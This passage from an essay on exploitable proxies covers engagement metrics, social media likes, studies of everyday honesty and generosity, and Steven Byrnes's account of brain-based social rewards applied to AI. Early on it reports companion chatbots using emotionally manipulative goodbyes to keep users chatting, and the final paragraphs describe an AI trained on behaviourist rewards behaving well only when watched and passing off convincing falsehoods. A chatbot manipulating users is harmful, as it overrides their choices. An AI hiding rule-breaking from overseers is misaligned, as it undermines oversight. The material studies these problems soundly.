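An app can also use an attachment to override what the user has decided to do, even if it does no lasting damage to the user's other relationships. De Freitas and colleagues studied the moment when people try to leave companion apps. Users could just close the app, but on the three services they examined, between 11 and 23 percent of conversations included a farewell, as did over half of the most engaged conversations. Because a chatbot replies, leaving can seem to call for good manners in a way that switching off a television newsreader does not.

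A farewell also means that a company is about to lose a user's attention, and companies that earn money from subscriptions and advertising have a reason to prolong the conversation. De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o pose as a user of six popular apps and say goodbye after four exchanges of messages. They recorded the replies to 200 of these farewells on each app. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4 percent of replies used emotional manipulation, ranging from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz. Some characters complained that the user was leaving too soon, and others described physically holding the user back.

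The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for mental wellness, produced no such replies, so companion apps evidently don't need them. The audit doesn't show where the manipulative replies came from. Companies may have asked for them or trained their models to prolong conversations, or the models may have imitated melodramatic characters in fiction.

To test whether these replies work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a bot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. When Jessie just wished them well, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds. They stayed for 98 seconds when Jessie replied, "But before you go, I want to say one more thing", and for 42 seconds when it replied with a plea that began "I exist solely for you, remember?"

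Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, while several of the other replies made people angry enough to answer back. People did not stay because they were enjoying themselves or because the pleas made them feel guilty. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after the goodbye. In three quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43 percent they were polite about it. One person reassured Jessie, "You have been more than enough." Guilt might matter more to someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year.

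Time spent in an app is a proxy for how much people value it. In this experiment, people stayed longer without enjoying it more, so a developer who judged the replies by time alone would have chosen the wrong ones. In a further experiment, though, manipulative goodbyes made people more inclined to quit the app and criticize it to others, especially when the language was needy or coercive. The promise of one more thing kept people longest and was neither needy nor coercive, so a company could still use it after dropping the lines its users resented most.

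## Status seeking when approval is counted

Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, define status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that people give someone who seems able to help them reach their goals. A woman who is popular at work but never asked for advice belongs, but has little status. Deference that people give because they must is power, so a supervisor who owes his job to his uncle can make his staff obey him and still have no status among them.

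Anderson and colleagues reviewed research from several fields and concluded that people want status for its own sake. Respected people tend to be happier and healthier and to have higher self-esteem. People keep track of their standing, prefer groups in which they will rank higher, and react strongly to any threat to their status. These patterns appear across cultures, ages and personalities. Status is distinct from money and power, which sceptics had pointed out do little for happiness. A rich person, for example, gets no deference for their money from equally rich neighbours.

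It is harder to show that people want status for its own sake. Respected people also get more say in decisions and better access to scarce resources, which could explain some of their health and happiness.

Status is an exploitable proxy because people award it for the value they think someone has. A confident person who is bad at their job can win a lot of status. But groups usually look for willingness to help as well as ability, so people who want status have a reason to be generous when others are watching.

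### Giving in public

In *Giving for Glory in Social Dilemmas*, Hardy and Van Vugt (2006) tested this with 66 students in groups of three. Each student divided 100 pence between a private fund and a group fund, which the researchers doubled and shared equally among the three. Every penny given earned the group two pence but returned only two thirds of a penny to the giver. In half the groups, members then saw what each other had given. Everyone rated the others' standing, chose a leader and played a second round.

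In the public groups, people who gave more had higher standing (a correlation of 0.60), and 82 percent of members chose the highest giver as leader. In the private groups, where nobody knew who had given what, 36 percent did, which is about what guessing would produce. In the second round, giving rose only in the public groups, where it averaged 68 pence, compared with 57 in the private ones. Some of the increase may have been imitation, because members of the public groups had also learned how generous the others were.

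Some of the questions about standing asked how good each member was at earning money for the group, and generous members were clearly good at this. A second experiment, with 150 students, asked more directly about respect, influence and status. The students took money from a shared pot of 500 pence and got nothing if together they took more than it held. Those who took least had the highest standing, and the others much preferred them as partners for a later task. The published version of the research, Van Vugt's *Nice Guys Finish First*, also reports that generosity earned more status when it cost the giver more.

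In these experiments, wanting to be admired went along with treating others well, at least in front of an audience that admired generosity. Other audiences admire other qualities. In Kellogg Insight's *Nice Guys Finish Last*, Robert Livingston explains that generous people gain prestige but look less tough, which can count against them in a contest. In *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016) analysed 532,197 comments on online petitions and found that during waves of public anger, people who gave their names were more aggressive than those who stayed anonymous. The angriest people may simply have been the readiest to sign, but the finding still gives some reason to doubt that people behave better whenever others can see them.

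### Likes as rewards

A dinner guest can usually tell whether people enjoyed his story, but he doesn't get a numerical score. In *How Twitter Gamifies Communication*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen points out that Twitter, now called X, gives every remark an exact score that its writer can compare with anyone else's. A "like" might express admiration, affection or mere agreement, and the count combines them.

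In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) asked whether people respond to likes as laboratory animals respond to food. A rat that gets more food for pressing a lever presses it more often. The researchers looked for the same pattern in 1,046,857 posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three forums, two about fashion and one about gardening.

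In their model, a user deciding how long to wait before posting again weighs the effort of posting in quick succession against the likes missed by waiting. In a simple version, a gap of length τ requires effort C/τ and brings a loss from waiting of R × τ, where C is a constant and R is the average rate at which likes come in. The total is lowest when τ = √(C/R), so a user whose likes come in four times as fast should wait half as long. The user doesn't know R in advance and learns it by comparing the likes each post gets with the number they expected from earlier posts.

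For about 70 percent of the Instagram users, this model explained the timing of posts better than one in which each user posts at a steady pace. The gap between posts was about 18 percent, or roughly eight hours, shorter when a user's rate of reward was high than when it was low. On the forums, it was between 8 and 18 percent shorter. One group of users hardly responded to likes.

Something else, such as a holiday somewhere beautiful, might lead people both to post more and to collect more likes. So the researchers also ran an experiment in which they controlled the likes that 176 people received while posting humorous pictures for 25 minutes. On average, people waited 10.9 percent longer between posts when each post earned 0 to 9 likes than when it earned 10 to 19.

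This is good evidence that likes affect how often people post, but not that they affect people's character. A gardener who posts about her roses every four days instead of every five has much the same character.

### Learning to be outraged

Likes can also change what people write. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, collected 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Half of these people had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's US Supreme Court confirmation hearings. The other half, who were less political, had tweeted about an airline passenger whom staff had dragged off a plane. The researchers trained a program to recognize moral outrage, meaning anger or disgust at a perceived wrong, combined with blame or a wish to punish.

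When a user's outraged tweets received twice as many likes and shares as usual, the user expressed 2 to 3 percent more outrage on the next day of tweeting. That estimate controls for how much the person was tweeting, how many followers they had and how much feedback their other tweets received. The effect is small. For someone who posts ten outraged tweets a day, it amounts to about a quarter of a tweet more.

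More feedback than usual predicted more outrage in both samples, but less feedback than usual predicted less outrage only in the political one. Brady and colleagues suggest that people notice likes more easily than their absence. If so, users may pick up an angry style more readily than they drop it.

Two experiments, each with 120 people, tested whether getting more likes for outrage causes people to post more of it. Participants scrolled through a feed from their supposed new network, then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one. When outrage earned more likes, they chose it increasingly often. But the experiments gave them an incentive to collect likes, so the results show that people can learn what an audience rewards, but not how much they care about the reward.

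Participants also learned from the feed itself. In the first experiment, those who had just read a mostly outraged feed were about five times as likely to choose the outraged tweet as the neutral one on their first turn, before anyone had rewarded them. Likes then had less effect on them. Similarly, in the Twitter data, people in politically extreme networks expressed more outrage but responded less to feedback.

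Outrage tends to do well with audiences. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* (2025) cites work by Brady and others in which each word that was both moral and emotional raised a tweet's expected retweets by about 20 percent. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* (2026) interprets outrage partly as a bid for status, but notes that its connection to the brain's reward system is still hypothetical.

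### What the feed selects

How many likes a post gets also depends on how many people see it, and on most platforms a ranking algorithm determines that. The algorithm typically predicts which posts each reader will click on, reply to or linger over, and puts those first. This engagement is a proxy for what readers want to see.

To find out how good a proxy it is, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked for each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about every tweet, including whether the user wanted to see more like it.

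| Measure | Algorithm's picks compared with most recent tweets (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it, political tweets only | −0.18 |

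Readers slightly preferred the algorithm's picks overall, so engagement has some value as a proxy. But the political tweets it picked were angrier than the recent ones, and readers wanted them less. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026) suggests this could happen because some users, Democrats especially, reply to posts they object to, and the algorithm responds by showing them more of the same. The study's data fit this explanation but don't prove it.

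Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the roughly twenty tweets shown to each user by what the user had said they wanted. The re-ranked feeds were less angry and less partisan, but most of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. What people say they want is also an imperfect guide to what would be good for them or for public debate.

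Field experiments that alter people's feeds have found less alarming effects. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Guess and others changed the ranking on Facebook and Instagram and found no significant effect on users' hostility toward the other political side two weeks to three months later. This suggests that the momentary dislike a tweet provokes may not build up. But changing some readers' feeds doesn't change the incentives of the people who write the posts, so such an experiment can't measure what happens when writers everywhere adapt to the algorithm. In another experiment, Piccardi and others moved hostile posts lower in people's Twitter feeds, and people liked and shared posts as much as before. At least by that measure, a platform could show less hostility without losing its users' attention.

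### When a number replaces a value

*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes how people whose values are rich, subtle or still forming encounter a simplified version of those values, often a number, in their surroundings. Value capture happens when a person adopts that version unchanged and it comes to dominate their decisions. Someone can also chase likes without coming to care about them. For example, a charity's press officer may write angry posts because they raise money, and stop as soon as they no longer do.

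People can use a number without undergoing value capture. Someone who wants to feel healthier can aim for a daily step count, ask after a few months whether they feel healthier, and drop the count if they don't. They are still judging the number by their own idea of health. Nguyen contrasts this with what he calls application capture, in which people describe their values as before but judge success by the number. A scholar might sincerely say that she cares about understanding, yet judge each article's quality by how often others have cited it.

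Nguyen's main evidence comes from a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before a magazine began ranking the schools, applicants had to work out what kind of lawyer they wanted to be, because some schools specialized in research, others in corporate work and others in serving poor communities. After the rankings appeared, most applicants seemed to want the highest-ranked school that would take them. Many schools also gave up their distinctive missions, but their administrators may have acted against values they still held, because a school that fell in the rankings lost donations and applicants. The applicants are the better example of capture, though some were also responding to employers who cared about rank.

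One objection is that people often choose this. They buy a step counter because they know the number will make them walk more, and it does. Nguyen accepts that doing so may be worthwhile, but thinks people overlook what they lose. When he took up rock climbing, he followed the sport's difficulty scale, trying ever harder routes, and was miserable. He began to enjoy climbing once he aimed for graceful movement instead. Had the scale captured him, he would have ignored his misery, which was the best evidence that the goal didn't suit him.

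### From a first post to a habit

Suppose Tom, a geography teacher, joins a social network because his town keeps flooding and he wants people to be ready. His first post uses a map to explain which streets flood first. It gets four likes. A woman on one of those streets thinks about it for a week and then moves her valuables upstairs, but she doesn't go back to like the post. As Nguyen observes, likes mostly record first impressions, so the post's best result isn't counted.

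After a bad night of rain, Tom writes that the council would happily let pensioners drown. He gets sixty likes, far more than he had come to expect. In Brady and colleagues' data, that kind of surprise predicted more outrage the next day. Tom had been posting about once a week, but he posts again the following morning.

His next map gets five likes, one more than the first, but this now looks like a failure and he deletes it. Researchers call this "chasing the like" (Wadsley, Covey and Ihssen, 2021, *The Predictive Utility of Reward-Based Motives Underlying Excessive and Problematic Social Networking*). In that paper's survey of 411 young adults, those who checked social media most often tended to be looking for this kind of social reward.

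Tom's audience changes too. His new followers came for the attacks on the council, and the ranking algorithm shows those attacks widely because people reply to them. The maps do worse than ever. Tom also reads what his new followers write, and their tone begins to seem normal to him.

A year later, he still says he posts to help the town prepare for floods, and he means it. But he judges each post by its likes, which is application capture. If his neighbours now know less about which streets flood than the maps would have taught them, it is also proxy failure, because he has raised his score at the expense of his goal.

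Tom is in the learner role, and his followers are the raters. Nobody set out to make him angrier. Hiding the like counts for a month would be an easy way to find out how far the change has gone. If he returned to the maps, he had only been posting what his followers liked, but if he could no longer tell which of his posts were good, he had come to rely on the counts instead of his own judgement.

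### How far the change goes

Tom's story combines effects that researchers have mostly measured separately, and his change is much larger than any they found. The 2 to 3 percent figure may be too low for someone like him, since people who had been on Twitter longer responded less to recent feedback, perhaps because they learned most early on. The figure may also be too high, despite the researchers' checks, because a week of infuriating news could increase both outrage and the feedback it gets.

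Brady and colleagues measured only what people wrote, not how angry they felt. In a later paper, *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs about intergroup hostility*, Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked Twitter users how outraged they had felt while writing particular tweets, and asked readers to judge how outraged the writers had been. Readers thought the writers were angrier than the writers said they were. In further experiments, this mistake led people to think that whole groups were more hostile than they really were. A writer who exaggerates for an audience can therefore help convince others that rage is normal, and they may then copy it, even after the writer has calmed down.

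None of these studies of likes followed people offline to see whether they had become harsher with their families or colleagues. There is some reason to expect they hadn't, because what earns status depends on the group. Tom's pupils and fellow teachers don't admire him for losing his temper, so he still has good reason to be patient at school.

Scores can govern what people do offline when they grade it directly, as the law school rankings graded an applicant's choice of school. A step counter affects more of daily life because its wearer takes it everywhere. Nguyen describes a couple who went on a long European holiday with one of his relatives and wouldn't go to the opera with her because it involved too few steps. They also cancelled dinners with her when they hadn't reached their daily goal.

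## How common ordinary kindness is, and where it stops

Tom may well have remained a good neighbour, however angry he became online. People who take comfort from the human record assume that most of us are decent in this way. Researchers have tested that assumption by giving people chances to help or cheat strangers and counting how often they do each.

### Lost wallets in 40 countries

Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues handed in 17,303 "lost" wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries for *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019). A research assistant took each wallet to the counter of a place such as a bank, hotel or police station, told an employee he had found it around the corner, asked them to take care of it and hurried off. Each wallet was a transparent card case containing a key, a grocery list and business cards with the supposed owner's email address. Some also held the equivalent of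 $13.45 in local money. The researchers waited up to 100 days to see whether anyone emailed the owner.

Employees reported 51 percent of the wallets with money in them and 40 percent of those without, although one would expect more people to keep a wallet with money. The rate was higher for wallets with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tried a larger sum, and they asked members of the public and academic economists to predict the American results.

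| Money in the wallet | Wallets reported (three countries together) | Public's forecast for the US | Economists' forecast for the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 73% | 69% |
| $13.45 | 61% | 65% | 69% |
| $94.15 | 72% | 55% | 66% |

On average, neither group expected honesty to rise with the money.

Fear of getting caught doesn't explain the rise. Security cameras, onlookers and differences between American states' lost-property laws didn't meaningfully affect it. Employees also weren't sending the email and keeping the cash. The researchers collected some of the wallets and got back more than 98 percent of the money.

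Concern for the owner seems to be part of the explanation. When the researchers left the key out of some wallets with money, employees were 9.2 percentage points less likely to report them. A stranger's key is worthless to an employee, so those who reported a wallet because of it were presumably thinking of the owner. Many people also dislike seeing themselves as thieves, which Mandeville would have attributed to pride. Such pride is useful if it grows with the temptation, and people in a survey did say that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing the more money it held. The key made no reliable difference to their answers.

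Employees still failed to report about half of the wallets with money. Countries' overall reporting rates ranged from 14 to 76 percent, and national wealth mostly doesn't explain the spread. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, names Switzerland and Norway as the most honest countries and China and Morocco as the least. Some of the gap may come from how the researchers measured honesty, since they couldn't count employees who kept the wallet safe behind the counter but never wrote to the owner.

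Scientific American points out that the study doesn't show what passers-by do with wallets they find in the street. The employees were at work, where looking after lost property may be part of the job. They had also just watched someone else hand the wallet in, and Ethics Unwrapped suggests this may have encouraged them to be honest too.

### Fights caught on camera

Stepping into a fight is riskier than sending an email. In *Would I be Helped?* (2019), Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied silent security footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town. The conflicts ranged from animated arguments to serious violence, and no police were present at the start. Bystander interventions included making calming gestures, standing between the opponents, pulling an aggressor away and comforting a victim.

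At least one bystander intervened in 90.9 percent of the conflicts. The rate did not differ significantly among the three cities, although people feel much less safe in Cape Town than in the other two. Earlier estimates ranged from 11 to 74 percent, but they came from police files and from observers in bars, who can easily miss a small intervention such as a hand on a shoulder.

Philpot and colleagues found that a victim was more likely to get help when more bystanders were present. Each additional bystander was associated with odds of intervention about 1.1 times as high, which compounds to about 2.6 times for ten more people. They did not test whether each person is less likely to help when others are present, which psychologists have long taught happens because everyone can leave it to someone else.

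This is good news for victims but weaker evidence about the average person. The conflicts had about 16 bystanders on average and fewer than four intervened, so more than three quarters did nothing that the researchers counted as intervening. Some may have been calling the police or shouting at the men to stop, which silent footage can't show, and others may have held back because somebody was already helping. The researchers also counted everybody except the two opponents as a bystander, including any friends of the opponents. Pulling a friend out of a fight is kind, but it doesn't show that someone would take the same risk for a stranger.

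### Sharing money with strangers

Economists often measure generosity with the dictator game, in which one player receives some money and decides how much to give to an anonymous second player. Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, pooled the results of more than a hundred such experiments. On average, people gave away about 28 percent of the money. About 36 percent gave nothing, and about 17 percent split the money equally.

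These gifts depend on details that shouldn't matter much to people who only want the stranger to have more money. In the 1990s, Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues found that giving fell by about half when even the experimenters couldn't tell who had given what. Gary Charness and Uri Gneezy found that average gifts rose from 18 to 27 percent when players knew each other's family names. People also give less when the rules allow them to take money from the other player. Zhang and Ortmann found a clear effect of this in 2014 when they reanalysed the experiments in which Engel had found no significant one. The option to take money probably makes giving nothing look quite decent instead of mean.

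Higher stakes reduce generosity, though perhaps less than one would expect. In *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes* (2021), people promised a share of a €5, €100 or €1,000 lottery prize to charity before they knew whether they had won. The share fell as the prize grew, but was still about 20 percent at €1,000, roughly a month's pay for people their age. However, it is easier to promise money one may never win than to give away money one already has.

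In *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?*, 200 people in seven countries each received $10,000 from a pair of wealthy donors. On average, they spent more than $6,400 of it on things that benefited others, including nearly $1,700 in gifts to charity. Much of the $6,400 may have been spent on family and friends, so the gifts to charity are better evidence of concern for strangers. People who have just received such a large gift may also feel more generous than usual.

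### Choosing not to know

Players in a standard dictator game know what their choices will do to the other person. Outside the laboratory, people can often avoid finding out. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) tested whether they take that opportunity. Players chose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 each. When players could see all the amounts, 74 percent chose $5 each.

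Other players saw only their own payments. They knew there was an even chance that the stranger's payments were reversed, which would make the $6 option better for both of them, and they could find out for free by clicking a button. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) reports that 44 percent didn't click, and that 86 percent of those chose the $6. When the fair choice did cost a dollar, only 37 percent of players made it, half as many as before.

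Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people behave fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, either to themselves or to others. If this is right, people's feeling that they are fair is an exploitable proxy for being fair, and they exploit it themselves when they don't press the button that would show how their choice affects the other player's payoff.

Later experiments have mostly confirmed the basic result. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, replaced the button with two folders, so that staying ignorant took as much effort as finding out. Fair choices fell from 78 to 22 percent, although only 27 people were making decisions. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined results from 6,531 people. Forty percent avoided the information, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when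 experimenters told people the consequences.

But people sometimes avoid the information for reasons other than wanting an excuse to be selfish. Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, changed the game for some players so that the $6 or $5 (or a tenth of that, online) went to a third person. These players had nothing to gain from ignorance, yet many still chose without looking, perhaps because they were lazy or confused. Exley and Kessler compared the two versions across studies with 4,626 participants and estimate that concern for one's image explains at most 19 to 34 percent of the avoidance. Spiekermann also suggests that some people may sincerely believe that fairness requires less of them when they aren't sure what their choice will do.

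How the choice is presented also matters a lot. *Willful ignorance in social decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that the share of people who stayed ignorant ranged from 16 to 73 percent across 14 studies of this game. In one experiment, the share dropped sharply when players had to choose actively whether to look, and dropped further when the information appeared unless they declined it. The stranger who ends up with $1 loses the same amount whether the player was confused or callous, but confusion is much easier to fix.

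### People whom kindness leaves out

Some people care little about others even when they know exactly what harm they are doing. Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include callousness, manipulation and a lack of remorse. In a 2021 review of studies of the general adult population, Ana Sanz-García and colleagues put its prevalence at 4.5 percent, but at only 1.2 percent in studies that used the standard clinical checklist. Psychopathy is a matter of degree, so any figure depends on the cutoff. Even the higher figure is consistent with most people being kind.

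Psychopaths are too rare to explain slavery, however. It was legal in much of the world for thousands of years, and most free people living alongside it accepted it. Traders forced about 12.5 million Africans onto ships bound across the Atlantic, and many of the people who bought the survivors were known to their neighbours as loving parents and generous friends.

Social drives help explain how both could be true. Imagine a planter's son in eighteenth-century Virginia. His family and neighbours praised him for visiting a sick aunt and would have thought him very odd if he had apologized to a slave. The slaves had opinions of him too, but he had little reason to seek their approval. The people who taught him to be kind also taught him whom he was allowed to mistreat. If he had doubts, his friends' certainty would have helped him ignore them. Writing about racial discrimination, Spiekermann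 similarly argues that people find it much easier to keep a biased belief when everyone around them shares it.

The treatment of animals may be a present-day example. People kill more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, many after short lives in crowded sheds, and many people who eat the meat love their dogs. It isn't clear how much of this depends on avoiding the facts. Grossman and Hua describe a 2025 study that found mixed results on whether eating meat leads people to avoid information about its harms. Many meat-eaters know roughly what happens on farms, and some of them think animals matter much less than people.

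People can also care about those who can do nothing in return. The campaigner Thomas Clarkson estimated that about 300,000 people in Britain gave up slave-grown sugar in the early 1790s. Vegans today give up more than that for the sake of animals. But people organized against slavery only very late in its history, and vegans are still a small minority.

### What "most people" and "reliably" can mean

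Most people will treat a stranger decently when they can see what is at stake for the stranger and helping requires only an email or a dollar. That majority can be slim, though, and in some countries there is no majority. A large minority will give up much more than a dollar. Being watched seems to affect whether people return someone else's property less than a cynic would expect, but it seems to matter more when they decide whether to give away their own. We can't infer much from this about how people will treat those whom their community holds in contempt.

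It is harder to tell how reliably people are kind. If employees report 51 percent of wallets, perhaps half of them would report any wallet and the other half none, or perhaps each would report about half, depending on how busy the day was. A study that gives each employee one wallet can't distinguish these possibilities. The experiments on ignorance suggest that circumstances matter a great deal, because similar groups behaved fairly or selfishly depending on how the experimenters set up the choice. So a high rate of kindness in a population doesn't guarantee that any particular person will be kind next time, especially if someone else arranges the circumstances.

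### Success or misfire

Even if we settle on a figure for how kind people are, whether it counts as a success for social drives depends on what we compare it with.

Natural selection favours drives that lead people to have descendants or to help their relatives have them. When most of the babies people meet are relatives, a small face with big eyes is a good proxy for shared genes. But unrelated adopted babies and kittens arouse the same tenderness. The biologist Richard Dawkins argues in *The God Delusion* (2006) that kindness to strangers is a similar misfiring, though one he is very glad of. In his account, our ancestors lived in small groups of relatives and people who could return a favour, and their descendants kept the urge to help after they moved to cities full of strangers.

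Steven Byrnes gives a more extreme case in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. A supernatural being offers to get Byrnes's spouse a small bubble tea if Byrnes presses a button that vaporizes a planet of peaceful aliens. The aliens are too far away to ever affect anyone on Earth, and nobody will find out. Byrnes wouldn't press it, because the thought of the aliens' suffering would distress him, though it is hard to see how refusing could help his genes.

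When people care for strangers, adopted children or pets, something other than their own family has set off an exploitable drive. This is a misfire by the standard of genetic success but a success by the standard of kindness, since the child has a home and the pet gets fed. People who compare AI developers to natural selection tend to notice, correctly, that humans ended up wanting things that selection never favoured, and they worry that AI systems will likewise end up wanting things their developers never intended. People who hope for kind AI tend to notice, also correctly, that humans ended up fairly kind.

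We chose kindness as the standard after evolution had shaped our values, which is a problem because we are judging human values by human values. Any species might approve of whatever its own drives had produced. Still, the adopted child is better off whether or not we approve of our values. A developer can also choose kindness as the goal before training starts, which natural selection could not do.

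We could also ask whether people turn out the way those who raised them wanted. The planter's son fully met that standard. In some ways this is the closest comparison to preference training, where a model learns to do what its raters reward, even when the raters are wrong.

Some people doubt that kindness to strangers was a misfire. It may have benefited the helper, because the stranger might return the favour or onlookers might think better of the helper, as Hardy and Van Vugt's volunteers did of generous members of their groups. Suppose a favour takes 1 unit of effort and a lasting partnership with the stranger would be worth 20. Helping then benefits the helper on average if the chance of a partnership is greater than 1 in 20. In 2011, Andrew Delton, Max Krasnow, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby simulated evolution under this kind of uncertainty, and generosity evolved even toward partners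 who would probably never return.

Adoption and pet-keeping can partly fit this view. The anthropologist Joan Silk found in 1980 that people in Oceania mostly adopted the children of relatives, and dogs have long been useful as guards and hunters. Caring about goldfish or distant aliens is harder to explain as an investment. Defenders of the view can reply that a drive only needs to be beneficial on average, so it will sometimes operate where there is nothing to gain. In saying so, they concede that misfires happen, and the remaining disagreement is about how common they are.

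Even if kindness evolved because it helped people pass on their genes, kind people needn't be calculating. Hunger evolved because eating keeps us alive, but a hungry person simply wants food. However, if helping others usually served people's genes, then the social drives were fairly good proxies for genetic success, and human kindness is a poor example of something good coming from a proxy that failed to track it.

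It would also predict the least kindness toward those who can neither return a favour nor damage anyone's reputation. Slaves and farm animals have mostly been in that position, and their treatment fits the prediction well. The families who gave up sugar fit it less well, because slaves in the Caribbean could do nothing for them in return, although fellow campaigners may have admired them for it.

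## Why social drives might produce kindness despite being exploitable

The British families who gave up slave-grown sugar never met the people they were trying to help, and they would have lost nothing by eating it in secret. This is odd if people learn mainly from reward. A child who touches a hot stove learns to avoid stoves, and adults should likewise learn that nothing bad happens to them when they neglect distant strangers.

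Steven Byrnes argues that some of the brain's rewards depend on what a person is thinking, so thinking about a suffering stranger feels bad wherever the stranger is. He has developed this idea in a series of posts since 2024. He expects someone to build AI that learns the way the brain does, and he wants to know how one might make it care about people. Several steps in his account are conjecture, and in 2026 he changed his mind about how important one of them is.

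### From faces to feelings

Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers. The learning part, which includes the cortex, starts with almost no knowledge and builds a person's understanding of the world from experience. Genes largely specify the steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which produces rewards such as the pleasure of eating when hungry. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, which is sympathetic to this division, compares the learning part to an artificial neural network that could learn almost anything, with the steering part setting its goals.

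The division makes social drives hard to explain. Suppose a friend tells you that a colleague admires your work, and you feel pleased. But your idea of that colleague is a pattern of brain activity that didn't exist when you were born, so your genes can't have specified that this pattern should lead to a reward. Byrnes proposes a solution in the 2024 post *Neuroscience of human social instincts*.

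Byrnes thinks people are born with crude detectors in the brainstem for faces, voices and the way people walk, much as they have one for skittering spiders. Newborns turn to follow face-like patterns more than scrambled ones. Such detectors make mistakes. The spider detector may respond to a centipede and miss a spider that sits still. When a detector for people responds, it switches on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of one's own species).

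Next, another part of the brain learns to predict from a person's thoughts when the flag is about to come on. After enough practice, this predictor can switch the flag on without the detectors. Someone told there is a spider behind him shudders before he sees it. Similarly, the thought of an absent friend can set off a reaction that originally required her face or voice.

The flag also helps separate other people's feelings from one's own. Byrnes suggests that when it comes on, attention shifts away from the sensations of one's own body for a fraction of a second, so any feeling the brain represents at that moment probably belongs to the other person. If your boss Zoe looks stressed, seeing her brings the idea of stress to mind, and a predictor that learned from your own stress responds to it. Because the flag is on, the steering part can treat this as Zoe's stress rather than yours, without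 you having to imagine the world from her point of view.

The last step turns Zoe's feelings into rewards. If you regard her as a friend, her pleasure is rewarding and her distress is unpleasant. If you regard her as an enemy, it is the other way round. The reaction is stronger when the encounter feels important, so a boss's mood may affect you more than a neighbour's even if you like them equally. Byrnes draws this as a circuit, but we can write it roughly as:

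reward ≈ importance of the encounter × friend (+) or enemy (−) × how pleased the person seems

*Social drives 1*, a post from 2025, divides the results into four kinds according to whether the other person is thinking about you.

| | They are thinking about something else | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to think well of you |
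| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

Byrnes thinks Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward come from the same circuit. Its detectors respond especially strongly when someone turns to face you, looks you in the eye or calls out to you. At such moments the other person is nearly always thinking about you, so a large share of the reward comes when people are pleased with you in particular. This could explain why some people care more about admiration than about others' welfare. Someone who reacts strongly to eye contact but barely notices a voice across the room would get most of her social rewards from being liked.

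Byrnes is sure about the detectors and predictors, fairly comfortable with the shift of attention, and much less certain about the circuit that produces the rewards. He can only guess which neurons carry the flag.

The switch between friend and enemy also looks too simple. A reader of *Social drives 1* pointed out that people can feel compassion for an injured enemy soldier while still wanting his side to lose. The circuit could produce this if the soldier seems like an enemy one moment and a hurt young man the next. But the more freely people can switch, the harder the theory is to disprove.

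### From approval to pride

If thoughts alone can bring rewards, people don't have to wait for real approval. An hour after a conversation, you may realize that a puzzling remark was a compliment and feel pleased, although nobody is there. You can get a weaker form of this pleasure by imagining what your friends would think if they could see you now. Byrnes believes most people get such rewards thousands of times a day, usually without noticing.

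Byrnes thinks pride comes from an innate reward for other people's good opinion. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* describes someone saving up for a car that she will buy in three months. Saving is uncomfortable, but Byrnes thinks it benefits her immediately, because she is already proud of her plan. She tells her friends how it is going, or imagines telling them. Over the years, people come to see themselves as the sort of person their friends and heroes would admire, and they try to live up to that even in private. This resembles the desire to deserve praise that Adam Smith described, although Byrnes derives it from the innate reward.

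As with the planter's son in Virginia, this kind of pride is only as good as the people whose approval matters.

### Why Byrnes calls most AI rewards behaviourist

In reinforcement learning, a system learns to repeat whatever led to a reward. Byrnes calls a reward behaviourist if it depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world. A chess program's reward for winning is behaviourist because it is the same whatever the program calculated. Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward are not behaviourist, because they also depend on what the person is thinking.

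Suppose you secretly press a reward button whenever you notice your robot following the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to want you to *notice* it following them, rather than to take pride in following them as people often do, because it loses nothing when it breaks them behind your back. A reward model that scores only the finished answer has a similar weakness, since it may give a convincing falsehood the same score as the truth.

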